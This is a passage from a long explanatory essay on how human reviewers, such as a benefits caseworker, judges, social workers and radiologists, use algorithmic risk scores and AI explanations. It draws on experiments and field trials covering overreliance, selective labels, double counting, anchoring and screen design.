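| Used-car prices, car buyers (Mishra and colleagues) | 40.0 | 37.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
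| Visual puzzles, students (Cohen and colleagues) | 33.7 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 62.0 |
| Law-school questions, students (Cohen and colleagues) | 27.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 89.2 |

On the law-school questions, students who saw rationales did much better than those who saw only the AI's answers, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for the answers-only group and 60 per cent for the AI alone. They still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

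I would like to see this repeated before an office relied on it. With 20 students in each group and four wrong answers per student, the improvement in catching errors amounts to 38 correct decisions out of 80 instead of 22. Every decision was about one of the same four wrong answers, so a single rationale with an unusually obvious flaw could have had a large effect. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests one of them is a copying mistake.

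The result is also hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations lowered accuracy on law-school questions when the model was wrong. In that study, a person wrote a plausible argument for each wrong answer. ChatGPT-5 generated explanations for its own wrong answers, and perhaps its reasoning contained gaps that a careful reader could find. But Cohen and colleagues gave another 20 students the explanations from the earlier study, and those students corrected wrong answers 36.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than students who saw no explanation. So the way people wrote the earlier explanations can't fully account for the different results.

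### What the meta-analyses measure

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, as in an office that buys a model because it outperforms its caseworkers, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

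In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a much larger analysis of generative AI, carried out mostly by AI agents. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with data up to 26 October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

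In the new analysis, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed a larger improvement over people working alone than those in which it didn't (p = 0.002), but this comparison can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction that comes with it. If explanations only made people follow the AI more, they would still increase the improvement whenever the AI was more accurate than the people, as it usually was in decision tasks. The experiments also differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They had checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand.

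An earlier meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite compared explanations with predictions alone. It found that AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

### What extra agreement is worth

The usual effect of an explanation, then, is that people agree with the model more, whether it is right or wrong. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. If an explanation makes people follow it d percentage points more often in every kind of case, their accuracy changes by:

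p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

At the benefits office, where 71 in 100 flags are right, 10 extra points of agreement would add 4.2 points of accuracy. A defender of the tested score might therefore come to favor explanations. They seem to discourage bad overrides, as he wanted a cap to do, and caseworkers would probably resent them less than a cap.

When the reporting deadline moves and only half the flags are right, the same 10-point rise in agreement does not improve accuracy. Among flagged agency workers, where only 40 per cent of claims contain an error, it lowers accuracy by 2 points. The explanation helps only while the model stays accurate, and it doesn't make the caseworker any better at noticing when the model isn't. An office that wants fewer overrides can say so openly and set a limit, instead of giving staff an explanation that they will mistake for help in checking.

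The formula also assumes that the explanation affects right and wrong cases equally. An explanation can do better than the formula predicts if it helps people see which cases are wrong, as it did on the law-school questions.

### Mistakes that a reviewer can see

Explanations seem to help people catch errors mostly when they expose a mistake that takes less effort to check than the task takes to do. Otherwise they mainly make people more confident. The mazes fit this pattern, because a person can follow a suggested path and see whether it works. The law-school questions may fit it too, because the rationale is an argument about a short text on the same screen. A rationale about a visual puzzle is harder to check because it describes shapes in words, so a student has to translate each sentence back into the picture and more or less solve the puzzle again. Whether a tutor's praise was effective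 is a matter of judgement, so a rationale for either answer can be free of plain errors. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, quotations misled raters less than the model's reasoning did, which also fits the pattern.

The apartment experiments don't quite fit, and they suggest that an easy check helps only if the reviewer notices there is something to check. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked out in seconds that two extra bathrooms had added $700,000, and most people could tell without a property expert that this is unreasonable. People still didn't check, apparently because nothing drew their attention to the bathrooms.

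This account was also partly formed after the results were known. Vasconcelos and colleagues provide the best evidence for it because they directly varied how much effort checking took, but they used only mazes. The other studies differed in their tasks, models and participants, so ease of checking is one of several possible reasons their results differed.

If the account is right, an average can hide two opposite effects. Of the 100 flagged claims, 29 are correct. Ten of these have a wrong record, and the other 19 have accurate records. Suppose the caseworker catches 5 of the 10 and 9 of the 19 when she sees only a score. With an explanation, she catches 9 of the 10 because it helps her find the wrong records. But she catches only 5 of the 19, because she sees that the records behind those flags are accurate and finds the flags more convincing. She catches 14 in both cases, so a trial that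 counted only the total would show no effect from the explanation.

The office could keep the gain and avoid some of the loss by changing the explanation. Instead of "Flagged because of a recent change of address", it could read "The file shows a move in March. Check this against the tenancy agreement", which tells the reviewer what to check. Where the records are accurate, it could add that 29 of every 100 claims with the same three factors turn out to be correct. None of these experiments tested this wording.

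### Car buyers, students and caseworkers

Most of these participants were not professionals, and nobody lost an income if they were wrong. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone a flat £2.50. People might read explanations more critically if a mistake mattered. The maze study supports this, because higher rewards reduced overreliance. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people recruited through crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants, though that comparison is exploratory too. So the experiments may underestimate how much an explanation would help a conscientious caseworker.

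Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice somewhat more than people recruited online, but they also rejected more of the right advice and were less accurate overall. Rationales increased overreliance across the two groups. A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians help from models that were deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly, according to *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?*

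The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. These figures are averages over all the scans, so they don't show whether the explanations helped the surgeons catch the AI's mistakes.

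Higher-stakes work can also bring more time pressure. A caseworker with 30 files waiting may care a great deal about the claimant and still have less time per decision than a student solving one puzzle for a cash prize. If reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, the higher stakes make her more likely to check, but the queue makes her less likely to. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a real office.

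The experiments also don't test the main use that supporters of explanations have in mind, which is telling a caseworker which record to fetch from somewhere else. Participants generally had everything they needed on the screen. For example, the car buyers could see the photographs, and the tutors could read the praise. Explanations could fail in all of these experiments and still help a reviewer find the relevant records in a large file, although supporters haven't produced evidence that they do.

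A benefits office could fill this gap by planting two kinds of wrong flag. In the first, a record is false and the correct document is in the file. In the second, the records the formula used are accurate, but another document, such as the employer's letter about holiday pay, shows that the claim is correct. Half the caseworkers would see only the score, and half would also see the explanation. If the explanation raised the share of planted errors caught from 40 to 50 per cent, the office would need about 385 errors of each kind in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because each caseworker would review several. I expect the explanation to help with the false records and to do nothing, or some harm, with the holiday-pay letters.

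## Do reviewers know things the score does not?

A caseworker who reads the employer's letter about holiday pay knows something the formula can't take into account, because letters aren't among its inputs. Economists call this private information, meaning facts that one party has and another lacks. It is the best reason to have a person review a score before a decision is made, because a reviewer who had only the formula's inputs, and combined them less consistently, could hardly improve on the score.

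None of the five groups denies that caseworkers have information the score leaves out. Defenders of the tested score doubt that caseworkers can tell when that information matters, so they expect most overrides to make decisions worse. Supporters of explanations expect better overrides once caseworkers can see what the score already covers. Those who prefer evidence expect caseworkers to do well when they can open the records and badly when they have only an impression. Sceptics think queues, managers and fear of blame will often decide what caseworkers do, whatever they know. Those who think claimants are owed reasons say that claimants have much of the missing information but can't supply it until the office tells them what it suspects.

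### Decisions that nobody follows up

The office may never look again at a claim that the caseworker has cleared, but if she stops the payment, the recalculation will reveal any error. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes (the "labels") anyone sees. In bail cases, a court learns whether a released defendant comes back, but not whether a detained one would have.

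Counting only the known outcomes doesn't solve the problem. An office that graded caseworkers only on the claims they stopped would give full marks to someone who stopped one obviously wrong claim and cleared 99 others without reading them.

Random assignment avoids much of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that if researchers randomly choose which cases come with a score, they can measure how many mistakes the score adds or prevents, even though they can't count all the mistakes in either group.

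For example, suppose caseworkers review 100 flagged claims with the score and 100 without it. With the score, they stop 65 claims that contain an error and 15 that are correct. Without it, they stop 66 with an error and 12 that are correct. Let E be the number of claims with errors in each group, which nobody knows. Apart from luck, it is the same in both groups because chance divided the claims. The mistakes are the correct claims they stopped plus the errors they missed:

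with the score: 15 + (E − 65) = E − 50

without the score: 12 + (E − 66) = E − 54

The score therefore causes four extra mistakes per 100 claims, whatever E is. This method doesn't give an exact answer for the formula acting alone, because the formula would stop some claims that caseworkers cleared and nobody checked. Researchers instead have to work out the best and worst results the formula could have had.

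### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have been given a score from 1 to 20, which summarises hundreds of administrative records and estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker can decide against investigating only with a supervisor's approval.

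The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong inputs, often replacing a family's history with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to test whether workers noticed.

Workers often noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. They couldn't see the correct scores, so they must have picked up the risk from the phone call or the county's records. Workers were worse at spotting inflated scores. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports wrongly labelled as needing a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation,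 compared with 66 per cent of all reports with that label.

Workers' agreement with the corrected score shows that they noticed what was in the records, but not that they knew anything a working tool would have missed. Investigators' findings are a better test. In the same range of displayed scores, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, and for only 15 per cent of the others. This test still has selective labels, because no investigator visited the families that workers had screened out.

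De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The screen didn't explain the score or list its inputs. Workers might have spotted the fault in a list, or they might have seen a row of zeros and decided they didn't need to open the records. An office that lists a model's inputs should therefore link each one to its source.

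*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the risk assessment tool used by American immigration officers stopped recommending release in June 2017. The officers presumably knew as much about the people they assessed as before, yet they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often. Supervisors then became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release. The officers may have had useful information, but their organisation gave them little freedom to act on it.

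Allegheny's workers also seem to have corrected some of the tool's racial bias. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with the ones the tool would have made. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises their study as finding that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. A smaller racial gap doesn't show that workers knew more than the tool, because they could have closed the gap completely by choosing families at random. Testing whether they knew more requires following what happens to the children.

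### What happened to the children

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. Over 17 months, small teams of social workers discussed reports about 4,681 children. They could see a risk score only for a randomly chosen group of families. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's history with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. Workers knew what went into the score, but nobody explained why a particular child's score was high or low.

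The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. A child who breaks an arm goes to hospital whether or not a social worker has visited, so these records also cover the families that teams left alone.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

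The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, but they chose different families. With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The teams also got better at deciding which high-scoring children not to investigate. Without the score, children who would have scored 20 but whom teams didn't investigate later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With it, the gap was 0.1, although this improvement was only marginally significant.

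Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes support this, since they more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new when the score was available. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated reports, such as those where teams noted uncertainty. But the trial can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded people to think about the family's past.

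It is less certain whether the teams did better than the score would have done alone. The law didn't allow a trial in which the algorithm decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom only the teams investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

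Even with these generous assumptions, the teams with scores did only slightly better for realistic values, and the difference could be due to chance. The paper's abstract says that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation in efficiency and equity, which is too confident about efficiency. The evidence on equity is somewhat stronger. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, with no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm.

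### Judges who override

The evidence from bail hearings is much less favourable to reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The data come from one American city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

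Studies of this kind deal with selective labels by comparing strict and lenient judges. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained. How those people behave helps researchers estimate what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. An average across all judges would have hidden this, and a ban on overrides would have prevented it. A benefits office might plant errors to identify its best reviewers and let only them override. It would have to test reviewers more than once, because some of the best results in a single round are luck.

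A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict Angelova and colleagues. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Another formula turns those estimates into a recommendation either to release the person without a deposit or to require cash bail. The judge saw the PSA only in randomly selected cases.

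Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 of these cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time without seeing it and 75 per cent of the time with it. Seeing the recommendation didn't change the share of wrong decisions. But following it every time would have produced significantly more mistakes about who would miss court or commit a violent crime.

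The judge may have had information about these people that the PSA lacked, but leniency could also explain the improvement. The recommendation was cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25 per cent. If most people would have behaved well after release, a more lenient decision-maker makes fewer mistakes even without extra information. The county could have got some of the same improvement by raising the threshold for recommending cash bail. The trial also covered only one judge, who might be among the most talented tenth of judges.

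*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah. Its analysis takes account of the affidavits that set out the grounds for each arrest. These contain details that a judge can read but that a score based on age and criminal history leaves out, so including them should make it easier to find out what judges add.

How often judges follow an algorithm also depends on the personal risk they take by disagreeing with it. A judge who releases someone against its recommendation takes a bigger risk than one who releases the same person in line with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Describing this Kentucky research in *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) notes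 that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. They are unlikely to have known less about defendants in those weeks. A low override rate may therefore mean that reviewers have nothing to add, or that they know something useful but don't act on it.

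### Doctors who count the same X-ray twice

Radiology allows a cleaner test, because researchers can control what the doctor and the model each see. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. They varied whether the doctors also saw a model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model used none of this, because such records are hard to collect and share for training.

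A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy patch is probably pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they haven't.

Agarwal and colleagues graded the doctors against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who assessed all 324 patients. Hospital records wouldn't have been enough, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and patients get further tests only if somebody already suspects a problem. Using the specialists' opinions avoids the selective labels this testing produces, but it measures agreement with experts, not accuracy. The specialists also saw the patients' histories, which may partly explain any agreement with doctors who had read the same notes.

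Seeing the patient's history brought doctors' assessments 4 per cent closer to the experts' standard. Seeing the model's probabilities made no significant difference on average, even though the model alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the doctors. The probabilities improved doctors' assessments when the model was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when the model was unsure.

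According to Agarwal and colleagues, the best explanation is that the doctors made two mistakes when they combined the model's prediction with their own judgment. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their judgment even though both were based on the same X-ray.

A simplified example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a condition, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. A doctor sees a shadow and decides that this patient's probability is 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. The shadow has multiplied the odds by six. The model notices the same shadow and also says 60 per cent. If she treats it as an independent witness, she multiplies by six again:

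0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 equal a probability of 90 per cent. But if the model's only evidence is the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 60 per cent.

The researchers told these doctors that the model used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples, and made them answer comprehension questions before they started. This suggests that listing a model's inputs may not prevent double counting.

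The Colorado teams also knew the inputs, and the score seems to have helped them. One possible reason is that their most important information, the new allegation, was different in kind from the family history used to calculate the score. The radiologist and the model, by contrast, were interpreting the same picture. Colorado's agency had given the algorithm a narrow set of inputs, partly to remind workers that their own knowledge still mattered. The two studies differ in many other ways, including that the Colorado workers decided in groups, so the comparison suggests this explanation but does not establish it.

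Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the model alone or to a doctor who doesn't see the model's prediction. This would be a poor reason to hide payslips from a caseworker reviewing a benefits claim, because the information that helped the doctors was the patient's history.

### The claimant in hospital

Suppose the man whose claim scored 0.71 changed address because he moved into hospital in March. The caseworker knows this from a note on his file, but the formula's inputs include the change of address and not the reason for it.

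If her screen shows just the score, she might count the move twice, which would raise the log-odds from 0.9 to 2.1 and the probability in her mind from 0.71 to 0.89. Or she might assume that a computer with access to his file has already allowed for the hospital stay, and leave the score at 0.71. A list of the inputs would prevent both mistakes, provided that it also says what the formula didn't consider:

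| What she knows | Did the formula use it? | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| His address changed in March | Yes | Don't count it again |
| He moved into hospital | No, it treats this like any other move | Ask whether the usual weight makes sense |
| He reported his income late | Yes | Don't count it again |
| He was in hospital on the deadline | No | Check the admission date |
| His payslips match his declaration | No | Treat it as new evidence |

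The weight of 1.2 for a change of address is an average over everyone whose address changed, most of whom were moving house. If a move into hospital carries no extra risk, the score should be 0.43. If it carries half the usual weight, the score should be 0.57, still below the threshold of 0.6. If the hospital stay also fully accounts for the late report, so that neither factor should count, the score falls to 0.23.

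She can't tell from the note alone which of these figures is right. A hospital stay could even make an error more likely, for instance if the rules reduce his benefit after a few weeks and nobody told the office that he had been admitted. The stay gives her reason to get the admission letter, compare the dates with the deadline, and check the rules for people in hospital, but it doesn't settle the question as the auditor's note or a professor's broken leg does.

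She would also have to recognise when a fact that isn't on the list of inputs repeats one that is. Suppose redirected post is twice as common among claims with errors, but only because people who move have their post redirected. Redirected post isn't on the list, so she might think she should count it, which would raise 0.71 to 0.83. But the formula already includes his move, so the redirected post adds no information and she should stay at 0.71. Counting it would be another form of the radiologists' mistake, and few caseworkers could be expected to work this out for themselves.

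The office could reduce the problem by asking caseworkers to base overrides on documents that bear directly on the claim, such as payslips, instead of further signs that the claimant is the sort of person who makes errors. It could also ask them to record the fact behind each override, and it could then check a random sample of both cleared and stopped claims. That would show whether notes about hospital stays lead to good overrides, and the random selection would avoid the selective labels problem.

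If hospital stays turned out to matter, the office could add them to the formula. The score would improve, and the caseworker would have one less thing to contribute. She would also need to know about the change. Otherwise, the next time she saw a hospital note, she would lower a score that already included the stay.

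## Do the order, layout and pace of review change the outcome?

The caseworker might read the note about the hospital stay before or after she sees the score of 0.71. A consistent reviewer would reach the same decision either way. If real reviewers don't, an office can make its reviews better or worse just by changing the order in which it shows the same information.

### Starting from the score or from the file

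Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or impression and then adjust it too little. A tested score is evidence and should influence the reviewer, so following it isn't anchoring in itself. The mistake is to weigh the same evidence differently because of when she saw it.

Suppose again that 20 in 100 of all claims contain an error, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. A score of 0.71 raises the odds to 2.45, so it multiplies them by 9.8. The caseworker also finds a fact in the file that is four times as common among correct claims as among claims with errors, whatever their score. It divides the odds by four, and the order makes no difference:

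score first: 0.25 × 9.8 / 4 = 0.61

file first: 0.25 / 4 × 9.8 = 0.61

Odds of 0.61 to 1 are a probability of 38 per cent. Suppose that whatever she sees second moves her only half as far as it should, measured in log-odds. If she sees the score first, she ends at 55 per cent and may well stop the payment. If she reads the file first, she ends at 16 per cent and clears the claim without much thought. Neither order brings her to the correct 38 per cent. Reading the file first doesn't prevent anchoring, because she can anchor on her own first opinion too.

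### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. An AI gave a confidence score for each finding, and a red triangle appeared if the score was 0.6 or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's output and could revise them.

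The eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was right 94 per cent of the time and their final answers were right 90 per cent of the time, so many of them would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more often. Those who saw the AI's output from the start were right 91 per cent of the time, a difference too small to show which group did better.

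The order did seem to affect which mistakes radiologists made. On findings that experts usually agree about, where the correct answer is most certain, radiologists who saw the AI's output first were right 96 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94 per cent for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. These gaps are about as large as their margins of error, but they are in the direction that anchoring would produce.

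If the same gaps held in the benefits office, where 71 in 100 flags are right, showing the score first would change the number of correct decisions per 100 claims by:

0.71 × 2 − 0.29 × 4 = 0.26

That is almost nothing, but reading the file first would prevent about 1.2 more correct claims per 100 from being stopped and let through 1.4 more with errors. An office that thinks a wrongful stop is even slightly worse than a wrong payment should therefore have the caseworker judge first.

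The two groups took about the same time, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, so this study doesn't support the usual objection that asking for a judgement first takes longer. However, individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. But those who answered first found the AI less useful, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

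Anchoring was also much weaker for findings that needed urgent care. For less serious findings, radiologists who saw the AI's output first accepted 76 per cent of its flags, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered first. For urgent findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, so it needs to be confirmed in another study. Professionals may think harder when a mistake could kill the patient.

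### Making people stop and think

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such steps. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time made suggestions and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

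When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time. Those who had to take an extra step followed it 48 per cent of the time, and the three versions of this step worked about equally well. The extra step raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time.

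The extra steps did not raise overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with them and 56 per cent without. People must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right, scoring roughly 67 per cent instead of 72. They became more sceptical of bad advice than of good, but good advice was three times as common, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

The 30-second wait clearly slowed people down without making them more accurate overall. The fullest display in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment did the same, at least for practised raters. Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments on asking for a judgement first, and those results are also mixed. One experiment found a marginal gain in accuracy, and another found neither anchoring nor any difference in performance.

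Designs that add a step to make people think were also unpopular, and participants rated them as more complex. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so an office that picks the screen its staff prefer may pick the one that misleads them most.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that the extra steps mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. This holds for giving the complete answer, both ingredient and substitute. On the AI's mistakes, those people improved from 2 to 11 per cent correct and the others from 3 to 6 per cent. But on finding the ingredient, the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points respectively. The study is therefore weak evidence that the extra steps help only caseworkers who enjoy mental effort.

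### When there is no answer key

Schroeder and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025) studied people labelling texts where more than one label is defensible, unlike questions about dogs' X-rays or carbohydrates, which have right answers. Among 410 annotators, those who saw a language model's suggested labels worked no faster than those who didn't, but they felt more confident. They also accepted so many suggestions that the overall mix of labels shifted towards the model's. When the researchers then used those labels to grade the model, its performance appeared to improve.

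An office that judges its model by its reviewers' decisions has the same problem. To avoid it, the office can have some caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the score, and test the model against only those decisions.

### A number, a colour or an instruction

The office could present the same claim in at least four ways:

- "Probability of an error: 0.71"
- a red band marked "high risk"
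- "This claim contains an error. Confidence: 71 per cent"
- "Suspend payment"

Of these four wordings, only the band and the instruction include a decision about where to draw a line. If stopping a correct claim is three times as bad as paying one with an error, the office should suspend payment only when the probability of an error is above 0.75. Below that, "Suspend payment" would be bad advice even if the score were accurate, and a caseworker who saw only the instruction couldn't tell.

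The best evidence on colour comes from the red triangles on the dogs' X-rays. A triangle appeared when the AI's confidence was 0.60 but not when it was 0.59, although the two scores mean nearly the same thing. The table shows how often radiologists reported a finding when the score was just below and just above the threshold for a triangle.

| AI's confidence | AI's output shown with the X-ray | AI's output shown after a first answer |
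|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.59, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 0.60 to 0.65, red triangle | 48% | 40% |

The second group also reported more findings above the line. They had answered before they saw any triangles and rarely changed their answers, so most of their 15-point rise must come from the X-rays themselves. The first group's rise was 28 points. The 13-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of seeing the triangle early, and a statistical model that Fogliato and colleagues fitted to all the confidence levels gives the same figure.

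The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, similarly warns in its draft guidance *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that a red risk score can imply that someone has committed fraud when they haven't. The hiring managers who only glanced at candidates marked red seem to have taken the colour as a final judgement.

A plain number leaves more of the judgement to the reviewer, as it did for Colorado's social workers. But the Dutch authority also warns that a bare "0.5" means little to someone who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. That is a good reason to show the base rate and the test record next to the score.

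Stated confidence is easy to misread. A claim scored 0.12 would appear as "No error. Confidence: 88 per cent", so a safer claim has a bigger number than a risky one. Stating confidence may not help reviewers much either. Buçinca and colleagues told one group how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and that group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and its explanation. The warning about bathrooms in the New York apartment experiment worked better, probably because it gave people something specific to check instead of a general statement of doubt.

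Instructions can have a strong effect, as the bail recommendations in Kentucky did. A caseworker might value the protection from blame that an instruction gives her as much as a judge does.

None of these studies tested all four formats on the same cases, so any ranking of them is tentative. An office that wants its caseworkers to judge for themselves should start with the number and its record, and avoid red bands and instructions unless its own trial shows they help.

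### Giving a reason for approval

If a caseworker has to write a reason when she overrides a score but not when she follows it, following it is quicker and can also feel safer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes how staff in Poland's employment offices were told in a handbook that the system would record any change they made. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check the changes and that staff would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm.

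Recording overrides is still sensible, and the EDPS recommends that organisations record and analyse all of them. But the Polish staff faced questions only if they disagreed. The Dutch draft suggests training reviewers to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. An office could show the same question on the screen for both, "Which document supports your decision, and what does it show?" To stop a payment, the caseworker might write "March payslips, £1,400 against £900 declared". To continue it, she might write "Employer's letter, £500 was holiday pay from February". If she can't name a document, she probably has no good reason to stop someone's income. When she can, her answer also gives her the most important line of the letter to the claimant.

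None of the experiments here tested this rule. Busy caseworkers might paste in the same phrase every time, so someone would have to compare a sample of the reasons with the files. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), its summary of responses to the draft, includes a less demanding suggestion, which is to give reviewers a way to record that they disagree with the algorithm. The office would then at least learn about the doubts of reviewers who felt unable to act on them.

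### Two minutes per claim

All these steps take time. Suppose the office flags 1,000 claims a day and has five caseworkers who each spend seven hours on reviews:

5 × 7 × 60 / 1,000 = 2.1 minutes per claim

The veterinary radiologists typically took 2 to 2.5 minutes per X-ray, but they had everything on one screen. They said complex cases in their real jobs take 10 to 20 minutes.

Each caseworker has 420 minutes to review 200 claims. A 30-second wait before every score would take 100 of those minutes, and a one-minute written reason would take 200. With both, the caseworker would have 36 seconds left to read each file. An office that adds these safeguards without adding staff or flagging fewer claims may do less checking than before.

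If a proper reading takes 20 minutes, the five caseworkers can read 105 files a day, and the office would need 48 people to read all 1,000. How the office handles the 895 unread files therefore matters more than what the screen shows. If it stops those payments automatically, it stops about 260 correct claims a day without human review. Continuing each payment until someone has read the file would mean that nobody loses income because of the backlog, but the office should then flag fewer claims, since it can't read most of them.

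Quick checks may do more good than thorough readings. Suppose, as before, that 10 in every 100 flagged claims were flagged only because a record is wrong, and that the screen shows each input next to its source, so that checking a claim's three inputs takes one minute. Checking all 1,000 claims would take each caseworker 200 minutes and clear about 100 claims, leaving each caseworker time to read 11 files thoroughly. If the caseworkers instead spent the whole day thoroughly reading 105 randomly chosen files, only about 30 of those files would belong to correct claims, so they could prevent at most about 30 wrongful stops.

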